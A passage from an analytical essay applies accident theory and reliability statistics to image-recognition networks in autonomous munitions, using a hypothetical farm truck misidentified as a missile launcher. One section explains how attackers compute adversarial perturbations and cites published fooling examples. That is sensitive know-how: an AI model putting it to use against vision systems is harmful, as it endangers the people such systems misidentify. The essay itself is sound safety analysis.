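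By this standard, the farm truck's label counts as an anticipated error, because a background that correlates with a label is the best-known kind of shortcut. A shortcut that remains after a competent search, like those in the COVID-19 X-rays, can fairly be called unanticipated. A strike resulting from such a shortcut still wouldn't be a system accident, because Perrow's definition also requires several failures and the designers had foreseen that a wrong label could lead to a strike. Downer's idea of an epistemic accident describes such a case better.

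### Training data among Perrow's six sources

Simpson blamed the Air Force's result on people who had "fed it the wrong training data". Wrong training data could fall under design, supplies and materials, or the environment in Perrow's list of sources of failure, and each suggests a different remedy.

Data seems to belong naturally under supplies, because a company buys or collects it and then processes it, as a refinery does with crude oil. An inspector can reject a bad batch of steel by testing a sample, but nobody could find the defect in these data by examining one picture at a time, because it was in the proportions of the collection. In the farm truck case, every picture of a launcher or a truck was sharp and correctly labeled, and the X-rays from Mount Sinai were genuine.

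Design fits better in most cases. The makers decide what to photograph, where and in what quantities, and these decisions shape the network's behaviour much as a drawing shapes a machine part. Changing the behaviour requires changing those decisions. The error in the insect photographs came from a procedure, the order in which student workers took them, but a researcher had designed the project.

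It is reasonable to attribute the error to the environment when conditions change after delivery. If the Air Force had bought a recogniser for oblique images and then connected it to a sensor that pointed straight down, the training data would have been adequate for the original use. The remedy would be a rule about which sensors the program may use, rather than a new collection of training images.

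An analyst should not count the training pictures and the ploughed field as separate failures, because that counts one mistake twice and makes the strike look more like a system accident. A field is a normal place for a farm truck, and it caused trouble only because the makers had left such fields out of the training pictures.

### An enemy who looks for the errors

An attacker can search for the rare inputs that cause mistakes instead of waiting for them to occur. The search uses the same backward calculation through the network as training. It finds how each number in a picture affects the score for the wrong label, and the attacker then changes every number slightly in the direction that raises that score.

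Many small changes to a picture can add up to a large change in a label's score. A colour picture of 224 by 224 points contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the launcher score is a weighted sum of these numbers and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes each number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), each change adds 0.0001 to the score, for a total of about 15. In the farm truck case, the launcher label scored only 2.3 higher than the truck label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.04. An ordinary test with blurred or noisy pictures would therefore almost never find the changes that an attacker can calculate.

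*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) collects examples of such adversarial inputs. Slight changes to pictures made networks label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. In another experiment, researchers shone a cheap projector on a stop sign, and a network read it as a 30-mph speed limit. According to the paper, no patch exists for these attacks because they exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning.

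*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) suggests why a patch is difficult. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a network mislabelled them, a dog as a cat for instance, and gave each picture that wrong label. They then trained a new network only on these pictures, which looked mislabelled to people. The new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the slight alterations must contain patterns that really do go with cats. Training makes use of such patterns because they lower the penalty, as bare soil did in the launcher pictures. Makers can't list them by looking at pictures, because people can't see them.

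Researchers disagree about whether the result of an attack counts as an accident. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a report for a Georgetown University think tank, describes a fictional scenario in which insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system. They paint patterns on school buses that the system misidentifies as enemy vehicles, and air strikes kill 140 children. Arnold and Toner count this as an AI accident because the system fails on an abnormal input. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a report for UNIDIR, separates unintended safety failures from deliberate attacks.

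Perrow defines an accident as unintended. The air force didn't mean to hit the buses, but the insurgents meant it to, so whether the strike was an accident depends on whose intention counts. Puscas's division seems better for Perrow's purposes, because "unanticipated interaction" doesn't describe a sequence that somebody planned. The failure rate is also no longer a guide to how often the system will fail. If one paint pattern in a million fools the system, aircraft will rarely meet it by chance, but an enemy who finds it can paint it on every bus.

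A strike can still be an accident if the deceptive paint remains after the insurgents' plan has ended. Suppose the insurgents leave the area and, a year later, a school is still using one of the painted buses. If the targeting system then leads to a strike on the bus, nobody intended that strike, and the old paint is another misleading feature of the environment, like the soil under the farmer's truck.

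## Whether backups and testing work as they do for ordinary components

Engineers who can't list the scenes that will fool a network can still test how often it errs and add a backup to catch the errors. If misperception is a component failure, both methods should work about as well as they do for valves and relays. Whether they do depends on how closely the test resembles the conditions of use, and on whether the backup errs on different scenes from the network.

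### Failures with a shared cause

Two pumps on one power line both stop when the line fails, however good the pumps are. Engineers often allow for common-mode failures like this one with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two systems errs with probability p, and a fraction β of those errors comes from causes that affect both. The systems err together if a shared cause occurs, or if each happens to err for its own reasons:

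probability that both err = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.2, the first term is 0.002 and the second is 0.008², or 0.000064. The total is about 0.00206, roughly twenty times the 0.0001 for independent systems. A force whose weapons examine a million civilian trucks should expect to attack about 2,060 of them instead of 100.

Nearly all of that total comes from the shared causes, so a third system of the same kind hardly helps. Assuming any shared cause affects all three, the chance that they all fail is 0.002 + 0.008³, which is still about 0.002. If a less similar second system lowered β to 0.05, the chance that both of two systems fail would drop to about 0.0006. Engineers can estimate β for pumps from maintenance records, but for networks they have to compare errors on the same inputs.

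### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification, and the computer uses the answer that most of the programs give. Avižienis, whose definitions of fault and failure support the component view, proposed the method with Chen.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nancy Leveson later wrote about accidents without component failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the procedure. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.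 Every program had to pass 200 test cases, and then ran on a million random ones. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

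Systems built by separate teams can fail together even if the teams don't copy each other, because some cases are hard for every system. Suppose every recognition system correctly labels the same 98 of every 100 trucks and has an even chance of mislabelling each of the other two. Each system then errs on 1 percent of trucks. Even if two systems' errors are independent on each individual truck, both err on a quarter of the hard ones, which is 0.5 percent of all trucks. That is fifty times the 0.01 percent obtained by multiplying their error rates. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes, gives the same explanation for similar mistakes by independent developers.

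Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which wrote 48 programs that passed the 200 cases. In the million-case run, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

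Two networks trained on the same pictures have a similar problem. If either the soil or the tubes would be enough to identify a launcher in those pictures, both networks may learn to rely on the soil.

### Two networks and the same picture

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same picture with how often that would happen by chance:

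κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers who are each right 90 percent of the time agree by chance on 82 percent of pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91 percent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. κ is about 0 for independent observers and 1 for observers who err on exactly the same pictures.

In one experiment, the pictures showed the shape of one object with the texture of another. The statistic κ measures how consistently two observers get the same pictures right or wrong, beyond what chance would produce. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of 0.068 with people but 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates. On line drawings, two networks with very different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, reached 0.793. Geirhos and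 colleagues concluded that combining networks might help less than engineers would like.

If two systems have the same error rate p, the definition of κ implies that they err together with probability p² + κp(1 − p). For small error rates, κ therefore plays almost the same part as β. The table applies this to a recogniser and a second checker that each mislabel 100 of 10,000 trucks:

| Pair | κ | Trucks that both mislabel |
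|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 0 | 1 |
| Network and person | 0.07 | 8 |
| Two people | 0.33 | 34 |
| Two networks | 0.71 | 71 |

These are illustrations, because the experiment used deliberately odd pictures and the error rates were far above 1 percent. Newer measurements also make the person look less independent. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted pictures for testing recent models, gives values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated earlier results and found margins of error too wide to rank individual models reliably. People still agreed with each other more than they agreed with models.

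The people in these experiments also labelled the pictures without seeing a network's answer, whereas a weapon's supervisor usually sees it. The Patriot crews saw their computer's classification and trusted it, so a person who could check a network almost independently may not do so.

Two systems can both be wrong without making the same mistake. If the network labels the farm truck a launcher and the backup labels it "other", the munition does not fire. Evidence on how often wrong answers coincide comes mostly from language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated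 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. If the same is true of image networks, more accurate components would be less independent backups for one another.

### Five detectors on a simulated road

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors, which are networks that find and label the objects in a picture, on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. One detector got 19.4 percent of the objects wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections. With a second detector of a different design, both were wrong on 9.6 percent. With five different detectors, all five were wrong on 4.4 percent. If every detector had erred independently at the first one's rate, the figures would have been about 3.8 percent for two and 0.03 percent for five.

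They also ran the first detector on pictures from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre. The detector was wrong on all five views for 9.7 percent of objects, so four extra cameras helped about as much as one extra detector of another design. A munition that circles a truck and runs the same network again might benefit similarly, though its viewing angles would vary much more than those of the cameras.

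Pairs of detectors with different designs were usually wrong on the same objects less often. Two versions of the YOLO detector were both wrong on 15.6 percent of objects, while FCOS and SSD were both wrong on 7.1 percent. But the worst of the 21 pairs, at 15.8 percent, combined SSD with a version of YOLO, so different designs do not guarantee fewer shared errors.

These percentages are also a best case, because they count an object as covered if any detector is right, and a real system needs a way to choose between detectors that disagree. On a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588. All five together scored 0.559 when at least half had to agree and 0.410 when all five had to agree. Four detectors under the half-or-more rule scored 0.609, but this gain over the best single detector was small and depended on the voting rule.

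### A second sensor of another physical kind

A sensor that measures something else is a stronger candidate for an independent backup. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector and a lidar detector, which uses laser pulses to measure distances, on 187,544 labelled objects from recorded drives. The camera detector found 46.4 percent of the objects and the lidar detector 60.2 percent. Both detectors missed the same 31.2 percent of objects, compared with the roughly 21 percent expected if their misses had been independent.

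Distance explains part of the difference, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors. Beyond 50 metres, both detectors missed 58.3 percent of objects. But even within 10 metres, both missed 5.2 percent, while their separate miss rates imply about 2.9 percent if the misses were independent. Size also matters, as the camera alone found 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks.

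The error consistency of the two detectors, calculated from these counts, is about 0.39, far below the values for the pairs of networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result supports the usual advice to add a different kind of sensor. But Cao and colleagues counted only missed objects, not how often both sensors give an object the same wrong label, which is the error that leads to a mistaken strike.

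In the farm truck case, lidar would remove the largest cause of the mistake because it doesn't register colour. The soil contributed 3 points to the launcher's score of 4.1, and its colour could account for much of that. But a lidar network could also mistake a row of irrigation pipes for launch tubes, because they have the same shape. If its makers also trained it on launchers on open, flat ground, it could learn to treat flat ground as a sign of a launcher, much as radar networks have learned to recognise the ground around vehicles. A check that doesn't rely on appearance, such as a map of farms, would share fewer causes of error with the camera.

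### One network in every weapon

Weapons of the same type carry copies of the same network, so an army can have a common-mode failure even if each weapon has only one recogniser. Scharre argues that this is a key difference from human error. People in the same situation may reach very different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

Suppose 200 gun crews each see a similar truck, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of mistaking it for a launcher. On average two crews will err, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 25,000. Suppose instead that 200 munitions with the same network see that kind of truck, and the network mislabels one in every hundred kinds of truck. The average is still two mistakes, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 200 munitions strike and a 99 percent chance that none does. Both cases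 would meet the same contract if it set only a maximum error rate.

Aircraft have come close to such a failure without any neural network. Scharre recounts that all the onboard computer systems on eight F-22 fighters shut down as the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing hadn't revealed how the software would respond to crossing it.

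Scharre's contrast is a matter of degree. People had an error consistency of about 0.33 with each other in the experiment with mixed shapes and textures, and the Army trained its Patriot crews to trust the same automation. Copies of a network also have an advantage, since one update can correct them all once someone finds the mistake. An army could put different networks in different weapons to limit the damage, but that would help less if their errors were as similar as those of the networks Geirhos and colleagues tested.

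### What an error-free test proves

A test with no errors gives an upper limit on the error rate, not proof that the rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the munition's network labels 3,000 pictures of civilian trucks without a mistake, the upper limit on its error rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A network with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of labeling them all correctly.

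To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the makers need 30,000 pictures without an error, and for 1 in a million they need three million. The pictures also have to be independent. If the 3,000 pictures are 100 shots each of 30 trucks, the makers may have learned little more than they would from 30 trials, which would show only that the error rate is below about 10 percent.

Adding a backup doesn't remove the need for this much testing. The makers can measure two systems at 1 error in 100 each, but they can multiply those rates only if the errors are independent. To check directly that the pair errs together less than once in 10,000 trucks, they again need about 30,000 trucks with no joint error. The problem is older than neural networks. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical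 Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require. Testing for an error rate around 1 percent is practical for both neural networks and ordinary software.

The rule of three also assumes that the tested trucks resemble the ones the weapon will meet. Suppose the network is right about every truck except those loaded with pipes on bare soil, which it always labels as launchers, and that such trucks make up 1 in 10,000 of the population from which the makers draw their test pictures. A test of 3,000 pictures has about a 74 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the makers report a limit of 1 in 1,000, which is correct for that population because the true error rate there is 1 in 10,000. But if 1 truck in 20 carries pipes across a ploughed field at harvest time, the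 error rate rises to 5 percent, fifty times the limit.

Ordinary components also fail more often in conditions their makers didn't test. A relay that lasts for years in a dry cabinet may corrode on a ship. But its makers know that damp, heat, voltage and vibration matter, and can test it well beyond the expected range of each. The munition's makers don't have a complete list of what matters to the network, so they can't be sure which conditions to vary in their tests.

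An army can keep the test result valid by using the munition only in the conditions the test covered. A navigation system can enforce a rule that permits attacks only near roads. No comparable device can enforce a rule against attacking trucks with unusual cargo, because recognising the cargo is the task the network fails at.

### What Perrow would have the army do

For component failures, Perrow relies on better parts and safeguards. For system accidents, he recommends making the system simpler or more loosely coupled. If that isn't possible, he asks whether society should restrict the technology or give it up. In *Normal Accidents* he proposed abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting some marine transport and genetic research, and modestly improving chemical plants and aircraft.

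If the munition's mistaken strikes are component failures, the remedies are more varied training pictures and a second sensor. If they are system accidents, the remedies are a pause before the dive, a person who must approve it, a ban on use over farmland, or no such weapon at all. Several of these measures would protect the farmer under either label. The label matters more when the network improves. A better test score is a reason to use the munition more widely if mistaken strikes are component failures. But if they are system accidents, a better score for the network alone is little evidence of how it will interact with maps, software updates and supervisors, and the army still has to limit how much the weapon could destroy.

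An army that adds a second sensor should also consider Perrow's warning that safeguards create new interactions, as the zirconium sheets did in the Fermi reactor. UNIDIR notes that catastrophes have happened despite multiple technical backups.

The warning hardly applies to a second classifier that can only veto an attack. If the munition may dive only when both classifiers report a launcher, the pair can't make more mistaken attacks over the same trucks than the first classifier would alone, however strongly their errors are correlated.

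The warning is much stronger if the second classifier can also count as evidence for an attack. For example, if the software adds the two launcher scores and fires above a threshold, two moderate scores could trigger a strike that neither classifier would have triggered alone. The Patriot's computer used the Tornado's missing identification reply in much the same way.

A pure veto can still do harm through the people who rely on it. Suppose commanders accept about 100 mistaken attacks in a campaign. With one classifier that errs on 1 percent of civilian trucks, they let the munitions examine 10,000 such trucks. After adding a second classifier with the same error rate, they multiply the two rates, as if the errors were independent, and allow a million. If β is 0.2, the munitions attack about 2,060 civilian trucks, twenty times as many as before. Crews may also tire of a veto that keeps rejecting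 real launchers and turn it off, as Uber did with the Volvo's emergency braking.
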